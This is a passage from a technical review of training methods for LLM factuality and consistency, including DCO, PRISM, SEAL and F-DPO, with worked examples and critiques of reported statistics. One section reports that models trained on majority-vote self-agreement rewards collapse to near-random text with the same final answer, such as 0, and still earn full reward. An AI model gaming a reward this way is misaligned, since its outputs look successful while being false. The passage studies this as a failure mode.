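|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.9 | 11.7–12.3 | 24.8 | 24.0–24.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.8 | 25.3–25.9 | 25.4 | 25.9–28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.4 | 18.3–18.8 | 26.9 | 25.1–28.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.9 | 13.6–14.9 | 28.0 | 26.9–28.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.0 | 29.0–30.3 | 29.3 | 25.2–30.5 |

Overall, accuracy barely changed. Only Qwen on MMLU-Pro and the larger Llama on GPQA improved at every noise setting. For Mistral on MMLU-Pro, 16 of the 20 settings scored lower than plain fine-tuning. Khadangi and colleagues emphasise the best settings, but picking the best of 20 after seeing the scores would produce an apparent gain even if the noise had no effect.

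The evidence on hallucinations is weaker. Grok 3, which also wrote the training questions, graded answers to 208 test prompts in 17 categories. Mistral's score rose from 93.3% to 100% on causes of disease and from 81.2% to 88.2% on scientific discoveries, but fell on animals and on the subjects of paintings. There were about 12 prompts per category, so a seven-point change is roughly one answer.

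### Paraphrases and translations in larger models

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the BERT experiment. It studied MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For one X-ray, the model gave "yes" a probability close to 1 when asked "Is there pleural effusion?", but gave "no" a somewhat higher probability than "yes" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?"

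They first fine-tuned the model with a two-way KL loss alone. Within one pass through the data it was answering "Yes" to everything, and accuracy fell to chance. They then added the cross-entropy on the correct answer to both wordings, weighting the two terms equally. On 158 test questions, the share of answers that flipped between wordings fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions and well within chance. On X-rays from a different dataset, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. In preliminary runs, giving the consistency term relatively more weight risked a partial return to the constant answer. However, these figures compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, and the BERT results show that the answer loss alone can produce much of such a gain.

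The answer loss can encourage consistency on its own if every paraphrase of a question has the same reference answer. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model to write paraphrases and select matching answers, then fine-tuned two Llama models on this data without adding a consistency term to the loss. Fine-tuning more than doubled the models' consistency.

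Translations are a harder test than paraphrases, because a model usually knows more in English than in other languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed direct consistency optimization (DCO), which needs no reference answers. It trains the model towards a fixed target:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · p_other(y)^β

Here p_old is the starting model's probability for answer y, and p_other is its probability for the translated answer when the question is in the other language. The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to sum to 1. This target minimises a penalty for drifting from the starting model, minus a reward, weighted by β, for answers to which the starting model gives high probability in the other language. The drift penalty thus replaces the answer loss in keeping the model from giving every question the same answer.

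Suppose the model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in English, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in Swahili. With β = 1, the target for Canberra is 0.77 in both languages. The Swahili answer changes from Sydney to Canberra, because the confident English prediction outweighs the uncertain Swahili one.

Liu and colleagues measured consistency by how similarly a model ranks the possible answers in two languages. They report detailed results for five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each aligned between English and one other language at a time. When the models completed factual sentences, consistency rose by 12 to 17 points, accuracy in English by 1 to 8 points, and accuracy in the other languages by 12 to 18 points. On general exam questions, consistency rose by 5 to 13 points, while the change in English accuracy ranged from −0.9 to +1.6 points.

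In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of consistency training from that of learning the right answers. They first used DPO to teach the models to prefer reference answers to wrong ones, then applied DCO. DCO raised consistency by a further 0.8 to 3.7 points but changed accuracy by only −0.7 to +0.2 points. As with BERT, adding a consistency term after the model had already trained on the right answers made it more consistent but hardly more accurate.

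It matters a great deal which language's answers change more. The table shows the results of aligning English with Swahili, a language in which the starting model was much weaker.

| β for English, β for Swahili | Consistency | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | | |
| 1 and 1 | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| 10 and 0.1 (English moves most) | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
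| 0.1 and 10 (Swahili moves most) | 56.6 | roughly unchanged | +4.2 |

The most consistent model was also the least accurate. A developer who chose β by consistency alone would have picked it.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared DCO with other methods on facts in 12 languages. Their own method is a form of RL with GRPO. The model earns 1 point for each language in which it picks the right option and loses half a point for an answer that is not among the options. It earns a bonus point if all 12 answers are right. The table shows changes in percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

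| | Accuracy, multiple choice | Right in all 12 languages | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Accuracy, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 |
| SFT | +6.9 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| RL with the bonus | +5.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 |

The multiple-choice accuracy covers the nine languages with the most training text, and the written answers come from a separate test. DCO made the model most consistent on multiple-choice questions but did not improve the answers it wrote itself. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mostly shifts probability among the options listed in the question. For Olmo, a model trained mainly on English, SFT raised multiple-choice accuracy by 4.1 points but did not change consistency, so training on matching reference answers does not always produce matching behaviour.

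### Questions linked by logic

Consistency can also mean that a model's answers to different questions are logically compatible. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 whether an albatross is an organism and whether it is not an organism, and it answered "true" both times. Their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model's answers obey a given rule.

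For example, suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.4. The rule is broken only if a daffodil is a flower and is not mortal, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The answers therefore obey the rule with probability 0.46, and the loss is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. Training can bring the loss to zero by making the model certain either that daffodils are mortal or that they are not flowers.

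To rule out that second solution, Calanzone and colleagues also use a version that takes the first fact from a database. If the database lists daffodils as flowers, only "flower and mortal" counts as correct, and the loss becomes −ln(0.9 × 0.4), or 1.02. This equals the sum of the answer losses on the two facts, so the rule already includes the answer loss and no λ is needed.

Calanzone and colleagues found that this training made models more factual and more consistent than ordinary fine-tuning when few facts were available. An earlier paper on the method, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), describes it as only competitive on implied facts when the training set was larger. This would be expected if the rules mainly help the model infer facts missing from its training data.

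### Whether consistency promotes truth

The case for consistency training is that a model that knows a fact should give the same answer however the question is worded, whereas a guess is easily swayed by the wording. There is good evidence for this. In Elazar and colleagues' tests, BERT-large gave matching answers to 65.2% of pairs of wordings when at least one wording produced the right answer, and to 48.1% when none did. Liu and colleagues found that a Qwen model's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers, averaged 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. Combining predictions favours the correct answer when the wrong predictions are the uncertain ones.

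However, a misconception that is common in the training text can lead a model to the same wrong answer in every wording and language. BERT-large attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show, although the right answer is in the product's name. Suppose that a model, asked for Australia's capital, gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4 in English, and 0.7 and 0.3 in Swahili. DCO's target with β = 1 gives Sydney 0.78 in both languages, so training makes the model more confident in the false answer.

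In von Rad and colleagues' results, DCO made the Qwen model right in all 12 languages on an additional 6.5% of facts and unanimously wrong on an additional 1.3%. For Olmo the figures were 4.7% and 2.6%, so more than a third of the newly unanimous answers were wrong. Consistency training seems to correct occasional errors on facts that the model mostly gets right, and to reinforce its errors on facts that it mostly gets wrong. Whether accuracy rises depends on which kind of fact is more common. When Liu and colleagues tested an older method that trains the model towards the majority answer across languages, Llama 3.1 became 3.0 points more consistent, but its accuracy fell by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 in other languages.

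Some questions only look equivalent. *The Simpsons* first aired as shorts in April 1987 and as a half-hour show in December 1989, so two similar questions about its first broadcast have different answers. Raj and colleagues included such pairs in their data. Liu and colleagues warn that strict consistency across languages could erase legitimate cultural differences.

Some RL methods reward a model for agreeing with itself, without checking whether the answer is true. The model answers one question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is true. Encouraging the model to explore does not necessarily help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if exploration treats all answers alike, their ranking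 by probability does not change, so the right answer may keep some probability but cannot overtake a wrong majority answer.

Training on majority votes can nevertheless work well for a while. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems in this way. On one large set of competition problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on the true answers. After 400 to 600 steps it began to fall, and later collapsed as agreement rose sharply. By then the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that correctly calculated the mass of sugar for a solution, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about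 a spinning wheel, and earned the full reward both times.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. The bonus in *PolyFact* avoids the problem by rewarding agreement only when all the answers are right. Both remedies require known answers, which the consistency penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

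## Penalising confidence in poorly supported facts during fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses known answers, which a consistency penalty lacks, but it can make a model less truthful even when every answer is correct. PRISM, from Xu and colleagues, still trains on the reference answers but penalises the model's confidence in poorly supported facts.

### Why correct answers can increase errors

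Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first worked out which facts a model already knew. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in repeated random samples. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them it did worse on other questions. A linear formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

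accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of all training examples. If half the examples are unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% for a model that has learned only the known half and 36.4% for one that has learned everything. The damage comes late in training, so removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when Gekhman and colleagues stopped at the best point. When they trained on unknown facts alone until the model had learned them all, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point.

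Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found a similar effect in longer answers. They measured FActScore, the share of the separate claims in a response that Wikipedia supports. Llama 2 7B scored 39.1 on biographies, or 55.4 when it could look up documents. Fine-tuning it on biographies it had written without documents gave a score of 37.9, while fine-tuning it on the more factual ones it had written with documents gave a slightly lower score of 35.7. For the 70-billion-parameter version, SFT on human-written responses lowered the score from 53.1 to 44.7. Correct claims per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, but wrong claims nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8.

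SFT is usually thought to cause hallucinations by teaching a model to assert things it does not know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this against another explanation, that new facts corrupt similar facts already stored. They taught models invented facts, some about places with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". Both should teach a habit of answering without knowledge, but forgetting grew sharply with the number of realistic names and stayed near zero even with a million facts about codes. Interference between similar facts therefore seems to be the main cause in this setting. The habit may still contribute, since *SEAT* (2025) describes models that expressed ignorance before fine-tuning on new facts and gave confident fabrications afterwards.

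Filtering out uncertain answers after training is only a partial remedy, which is a reason to act on confidence during training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that only about 74% of answers were right on questions where tuned Mistral and Qwen models had an average confidence of at least 95%. Declining to answer the least certain fifth of questions raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 points, because tuning had made the models more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

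### Risk scores and the added penalty

Xu and colleagues trained on 265,568 user prompts with responses written by DeepSeek-V3. They extracted 3.3 million atomic facts, the smallest separate claims in a text, and marked the words that state each one. Every sentence has a risk score r between 0 (well supported) and 1 (unsupported). A sentence's risk is at least as high as that of any sentence it directly relies on. If "The bridge opened in 1931" has a risk of 0.6, then "It was the longest in the country that year" has a risk of at least 0.6.

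The training loss is

L = L_answer + λ · L_risk

L_risk = (1/N_fact) · Σ g_t · r_t · [−ln(1 − p_t)]

The sum covers the N_fact tokens that state facts. For each of them, p_t is the probability of the reference token, r_t is the risk of its sentence, and g_t is a switch that two tests, described below, set to 1 or 0. The penalty lowers p_t without raising any particular token in its place, so the freed probability goes to the other tokens roughly in proportion to their current probabilities.

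The risk scores describe the text and are the same for every model. But in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the facts that caused harm were the ones the model being trained didn't already know. A well-supported fact that is new to the model has a risk near 0, so PRISM trains the model on it at almost full strength.

### Where the two losses balance

For a single token with the switch on, the two losses together are proportional to

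−ln p − a · ln(1 − p)

As in the earlier Sydney example, the sum is lowest at p = 1/(1 + a), which is 0.91 for a = 0.1, 0.67 for a = 0.5 and 0.50 for a = 1.

However, a is not the same as λ. The answer loss averages over all N tokens of the response and the penalty only over the factual ones, so

a = λ · r · N / N_fact

If a tenth of the tokens state facts, λ = 0.1 gives a = 1 for a token with a risk of 1, and a = 0.3 for one with a risk of 0.3. A small λ can therefore have a strong effect. The effect also varies between responses if the code averages over each response separately, as the formula does. The penalty on the same date is then four times as strong in a response where 5% of the tokens are factual as in one where 20% are.

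### Where the penalty switches off

Two tests, which Xu and colleagues call gates, control the switch. The first requires the reference token to be the model's current favourite. For the second, imagine multiplying the token's probability by 1 − r and sharing out the freed probability among the other tokens in proportion. The reference token must still be the favourite afterwards. If s is the strongest rival's share of all the probability outside the reference token, the rival would end up with s · (1 − p(1 − r)), so the second test amounts to

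p · (1 − r) ≥ s / (1 + s)

Any token that passes the second test also passes the first, which is therefore redundant.

Suppose the reference answer wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.80, Canberra 0.15 and everything else 0.05. Canberra has three-quarters of the remaining probability, so s is 0.75 and the right-hand side is 0.43. If the sentence has a risk of 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.56 and the penalty applies. If the risk is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.40 and the penalty does not apply, because Canberra would overtake Sydney. With s at 0.75, the penalty cannot apply at any value of p once the risk is above 0.57. A sentence with a risk of 1 is exempt whenever any other answer has a nonzero probability.

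When the penalty is off, the answer loss alone acts on p, raising it until the penalty comes on again. The probability therefore settles at the balance point or at the level where the penalty switches off, whichever is higher. The table shows where Sydney's probability would settle, assuming that a tenth of the tokens are factual and that Canberra keeps its share of the rest.

| Risk of the sentence | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
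|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 changes only the first row. More troublingly, at λ = 1 the model ends up more confident in Sydney the riskier the sentence is, which is the opposite of what the penalty is meant to achieve. Xu and colleagues justify the second test as a way to stop the penalty from training the model towards a different continuation from the reference. But the test also exempts from the penalty the claims most likely to be false. How much this matters depends on how many sentences have high risk scores, which they do not report.

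The tests also mean that the penalty is not supposed to change which token the model rates most probable on a training example. A model that always outputs its most probable token would still output Sydney. Any gain in accuracy has to come from how lower confidence on the training examples carries over to other questions.

### Whether risky tokens stay in the answer loss

The balance point exists only if the answer loss still acts on the risky tokens. In Xu and colleagues' formulas and their description of the training procedure, the answer loss covers every token of the response. In their component analysis, however, they write that the full method also uses "knowledge masking", which is almost the same name they give to a baseline that excludes from the answer loss every fact with an imperfect score.

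If PRISM dropped these tokens too, nothing would directly raise their probability. The penalty would lower it until the penalty switched off, and λ would affect only how fast this happened. With a risk of 0.3, the probability of Sydney would end at 0.61 for every λ above zero, given enough training. The phrase may instead refer to confining the penalty to tokens that state facts, which would fit the paper's remark that the mask determines where the correction applies.

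The ablation on Qwen3-4B is inconclusive. The full method has a factual average of 74.5 and a general average of 77.1. Without the mask, these averages are 74.3 and 73.0. With the mask but without the model-aware penalty, they are 73.8 and 75.0.

### Five weights on Qwen3-4B

The factual average covers HHEM (a model that checks whether a given document supports a response), PopQA and TriviaQA (both sets of short questions). The general average covers MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). The last column is calculated from the general scores without IFEval.

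| λ | Factual average | General average | IFEval | General average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 74.01 | 75.35 | 60.81 | 80.20 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 | 53.42 | 81.16 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 | 63.40 | 81.61 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 | 51.76 | 80.52 |
| 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 | 54.53 | 80.29 |

Xu and colleagues read these figures as a trade-off in which factual performance tends to improve as λ rises while general ability declines. They consider λ = 0.1 the best compromise.

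The evidence for this is weak. The factual averages differ by at most 0.84 points and go down, up, down and up again as λ increases. They also combine scores that move in opposite directions. At λ = 1, the PopQA score is 1.8 points higher than after plain SFT, while the TriviaQA score is 1.5 points lower.

The apparent loss of general ability comes almost entirely from IFEval. Without it, every setting with a penalty scores slightly higher than plain SFT. The IFEval score drops by 7 points at λ = 0.01, where the penalty should have hardly any effect, then rises by 10 at λ = 0.1 and falls by nearly 12 at λ = 0.5. If the penalty were damaging the ability to follow instructions, the damage should grow with the weight, so chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. Xu and colleagues report one result for each weight, with no repeated runs or error bars, so their results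 don't show how large such differences usually are.

Small test sets add to the noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 79.27 to 81.71 between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 amounts to four more problems solved. MMLU is much larger, so the fall in its score from 76.2 to 73.1 at λ = 1 is harder to attribute to noise. A heavy penalty may lower MMLU accuracy, though this result also comes from a single run.

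λ may still affect the results, but the experiment is too small to detect an effect of this size. The choice of λ = 0.1 was also based on the same benchmarks as the main results.

### Results on larger models

Xu and colleagues also tested two 8-billion-parameter models and compared PRISM with two other methods. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, developed SEAL, which gives the model an extra token for expressing doubt. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, developed NOVA, which trains only on examples whose content the model already seems to know.

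| | Qwen3-8B, factual | Qwen3-8B, general | Llama 3.1-8B, factual | Llama 3.1-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 72.98 | 73.86 | 71.47 | 47.31 |
| SEAL | 75.04 | 77.19 | 71.42 | 46.99 |
| NOVA | 74.89 | 77.78 | 67.15 | 49.14 |
| PRISM | 75.73 | 77.78 | 72.91 | 47.97 |

The gain of 2.75 factual points on Qwen3-8B is measured against a suspiciously weak baseline. After plain SFT, the 8B model scores lower than the 4B model on PopQA (54.9 against 58.5) and much lower on IFEval (45.7 against 60.8). SEAL, NOVA and PRISM all bring the 8B model to at least 58.5 on PopQA and 61.0 on IFEval. One unlucky baseline run would explain this pattern. PRISM leads SEAL by 0.7 points and NOVA by 0.8, and these comparisons do not depend on the baseline run.

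The rise in Qwen3-8B's general average is entirely due to IFEval. GSM8K fell from 88.0 to 85.7 and MMLU from 78.2 to 77.5, while the model solved four more HumanEval problems. On Llama, a 7-point rise on HumanEval raises the average despite falls of 3.0 points on MMLU and 2.8 on IFEval. The claim that PRISM improves factuality without harming general performance therefore holds for the averages but not for every benchmark.

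Across three models and three factual tests, PRISM scores higher than plain SFT in eight of nine comparisons, and in the ninth the two differ by 0.05 points. This consistency is stronger evidence for PRISM than any single gain, although the comparisons are not independent, because each model's three tests share a training run.

A more serious limitation is that all three tests reward faithfulness to a text at least as much as knowledge. For PopQA and TriviaQA, the model receives five retrieved passages with each question, and HHEM compares a response with a supplied document. The penalty is meant to reduce unsupported confident claims, so the natural test would use questions without documents and count wrong answers and abstentions separately. The model was also trained for only one pass through the data. Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm from unknown facts appears mostly in later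 passes, so plain SFT may have done little damage for PRISM to prevent.

### Reweighting the answer loss

A simpler approach is to keep the answer loss alone but give some tokens more weight than others. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pulls a reference token's score (its value before conversion to a probability) with strength w · (1 − p), where w is the token's weight and p is its probability. As long as w is not negative, the pull is upwards or zero. PRISM's combined pull on the same token is 1 − (1 + a) · p, which turns negative once p exceeds the balance point. A small w slows the learning of a doubtful fact, but only an added penalty opposes it directly. Li and colleagues note that this applies to one token's loss taken alone, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

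Slowing the learning may be enough, though. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, one of the methods that *PriFT* (2026) compares, sets w equal to the token's current probability, so the pull becomes p · (1 − p). For a fact to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, the pull drops from 0.99 to about 0.01, and the model barely learns the fact. That would avoid the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured, but it also suppresses new information that is correct and useful.

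Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, instead put extra weight on the tokens most prone to hallucination. They train Llama 2 7B to recall a relevant fact before answering, and multiply the loss by 1.1 on names and on other tokens they identify as important from the model's attention pattern. On its own, the method changed the TruthfulQA scores from 24.6 to 24.5 on MC1 and from 37.8 to 38.6 on MC2. When they combined it with TruthX, a method that edits the model's internal activations, MC1 rose from 50.7 to 51.4 and MC2 from 70.9 to 74.0.

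These combined scores are hard to trust. Hu and colleagues used one random seed, and their ablations report the highest TruthfulQA scores reached at any point in training. The headline figures are identical to those of the checkpoint with the best MC2 score. Plain fine-tuning on questions and answers reached a best MC2 score of 73.0, about one point below the full method. On MC1, the best scores differ by 0.36 points, or three questions out of 817.

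### A token for rejecting the reference answer

SEAL changes the target instead of the weight. Huang and colleagues move part of the reference token's target probability, normally 1, to a special rejection token:

α = τ · (1 − p_ref / p_max)

Here α is the share of the target probability moved to the rejection token, p_ref is the probability of the reference token, p_max is that of the model's most likely token, and τ is a cap, set to 0.5. Suppose the reference answer is Canberra and the model gives Canberra 0.30 and Sydney 0.60. Then α is 0.25, and the training target is 0.75 for Canberra and 0.25 for the rejection token. A further term penalises the rejection token when the model's most likely token is already correct.

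PRISM applies its penalty only when the reference token is the model's most probable token, and SEAL makes its adjustment only when it is not. SEAL also puts no permanent limit on confidence. At least half the target probability stays on the reference token, and once that token becomes the most probable, α is zero and the ordinary loss applies. Repeated training on one unfamiliar fact should therefore still make the model nearly certain of it, though this should take longer.

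Huang and colleagues also use the rejection token during generation. The model searches through several candidate answers and avoids those where the token's probability was high. Their ablation separates the effect of training from that of search. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy averaged over four sets of short questions.

| | Average accuracy | FActScore on biographies |
|---|---|---|
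| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 33.1 |
| Plain SFT | 35.2 | 25.0 |
| SEAL training, ordinary generation | 37.1 | 27.4 |
| SEAL training and search | 38.6 | 29.8 |

About half of SEAL's improvement over plain SFT comes from the training, which on its own beat plain SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and four question sets. SEAL only partly reversed the damage from SFT, as the biographies were still less factual than those from the model before any fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues retrained SEAL on their own data without the wider search, the factual average rose on Qwen3-8B, stayed the same on Llama and fell by one point on Qwen3-4B.

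The rejection token carries information about what the model knows. On questions that Llama 3 8B could answer, the token's probability was below 0.1 in 75% of cases. On questions it could not answer, the token was among the three most probable in 78% of cases. A developer can therefore also let the model output the token and replace the unfinished answer with an admission of uncertainty.

### Changing the examples instead of the loss

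These losses are all meant to limit the harm from certain reference answers, but a developer could also remove or replace those answers. Si and colleagues' method, NOVA, selects training examples partly by familiarity. An example counts as familiar if the model's own answers to the prompt agree with each other and with the reference answer. Selecting by familiarity alone reduced hallucinations but made the model worse at following instructions, so they combined it with a score for quality. Training on the highest-scoring 5% of the 52,002 examples in Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written responses, raised the FActScore on biographies from 42.4 to 50.3.

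Most of that gain came from using much less data. Three other ways of choosing 5% of the data, none designed to avoid unfamiliar facts, scored between 47.9 and 48.2, and NOVA's selection added about 2 points. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, NOVA had the best general average on Llama but lowered the factual average by more than 4 points.

To avoid training on doubtful answers, Lin and colleagues used the original model's own responses for prompts that call for facts and human responses for everything else. Their 70-billion-parameter model had a FActScore of 49.5, compared with 44.7 after ordinary SFT. It made 19.5 wrong claims per biography instead of 26.8, and only about one fewer correct claim. An automatic judge preferred its responses to those of the ordinary SFT model 51.2% of the time.

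Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It was much more truthful but less accurate than a model trained on the original answers. Wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%. Longer training also did much less harm than with the original answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) both scales the training signal by how well the model knows each item and teaches the model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge.

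Kaplan and colleagues kept the unfamiliar facts and added a different auxiliary loss. They first fine-tuned a model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, using the auxiliary loss to penalise the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the model's, with λ = 1. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak under plain SFT, but by about 2 with the auxiliary loss. The model still learned the new facts to within 1.5 points of plain SFT.

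The benefit carried over to ordinary instruction data. After fine-tuning with this loss on 15,000 Alpaca examples, a small Qwen model answered 85.2% of the held-out factual questions correctly, compared with 79.5% after plain SFT and 82.0% before any fine-tuning. Its responses also did slightly better in an automatic comparison of quality. These effects are several times larger than PRISM's, and the loss needs no risk scores. But it protects only facts the model had already learned. The model still learns new facts almost as well as under plain SFT, so it would presumably learn false ones from a faulty answer key almost as well.

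## Adding a factuality margin to preference training

Unlike SFT, which gives a model only responses to imitate, preference training also gives it responses to avoid, so a developer can include false answers among them. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method named F-DPO. The method needs a true-or-false label for each response and a number, λ, that sets how far training should separate true responses from false ones.

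### How DPO works

DPO starts from a common RL goal, which is to earn a high average reward without drifting far from a frozen copy of the starting model. A number β sets the cost of drifting. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the best model for this goal gives each response y the probability

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and p_ref(y) is the frozen copy's probability. Solving for the reward gives β · ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)], plus a constant that is the same for every response to a question.

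DPO then assumes that a rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(difference in rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The constants cancel in the difference, so nobody has to train a separate model of the reward. The loss on a pair is

L_DPO = −ln σ(β · m)

m = ln[p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)] − ln[p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected)]

The gap, m, is zero at the start of training and grows as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

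Suppose the frozen copy gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.60, and Canberra is the chosen answer. The loss starts at 0.69. If training reverses the two probabilities, m rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1. The loss is also 0.63 if Canberra falls to 0.10 and Sydney to 0.05, even though the model is then less likely to give the right answer. DPO has no answer loss to prevent this. According to *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used training library, DPO usually widens the gap by making the rejected response less likely rather than making the chosen one more likely.

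Like the answer loss, the DPO loss has no term for truth. If raters prefer a fluent sentence that calls Sydney the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra", DPO lowers the probability of "Canberra". Chaduvula and colleagues also use this example. Raters also tend to prefer longer, more detailed responses, which have more room for errors.

### Ranking responses by factuality alone

An earlier method, FactTune, uses no human ratings. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses to each prompt from the model, scored each one for factuality, and ran DPO on pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred response. One version used FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The other needed no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a language model, and scored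 the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one.

After SFT, Llama 2 7B made 12.2 correct and 5.2 wrong claims per biography. FactTune with Wikipedia raised correct claims to 17.1 and cut wrong ones to 2.0, so the model became both more informative and more truthful. When FactTune used confidence scores instead of Wikipedia, wrong claims fell almost as far, to 2.1, but correct claims fell slightly, to 11.3.

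FactTune has no λ because it ranks every pair of responses by factuality alone. This changed the style of the responses. GPT-4 rated the FactTune version of Llama 1 as less conversational than the SFT version on 77.5% of 40 questions.

### Swapping pairs and adding a margin

F-DPO keeps the raters' preferences except where they conflict with the facts. Chaduvula and colleagues began with Skywork, a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, and had GPT-4o-mini label every response as factual or hallucinated. To get more false responses, they also had a language model add two or three subtle errors to correct answers. If the chosen response in a pair was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two.

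The final dataset has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them the chosen response is true and the rejected one false. Both responses are true in 15,000 pairs and both are false in the other 10,000. The loss is

L = −ln σ(β · (m − λ · Δh))

where Δh is 1 for the 20,000 mixed pairs and 0 for the rest, which therefore get the ordinary DPO loss.

The method closely follows SafeDPO, which does the same with safety labels. *BSO* (2026) points out that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic addition and does not follow from the objective that DPO solves. Other methods also subtract a target from the gap, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes several of them as one formula. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) makes the target grow with the difference in quality instead of being all or nothing, so a toxic response has to end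 up further behind the preferred one than a slightly clumsy response does.

### What λ does

In F-DPO, λ does not multiply a separate auxiliary loss. It is a target for m, and its effect on training follows from the gradient. On a mixed pair, each step raises ln p(chosen) and lowers ln p(rejected) with a strength proportional to

σ(β(λ − m))

This push is always between 0 and 1. Chaduvula and colleagues do not report β, so the table gives the push for β = 0.1, the default in the Hugging Face library they used.

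| Gap reached so far (m) | λ = 0 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.993 |
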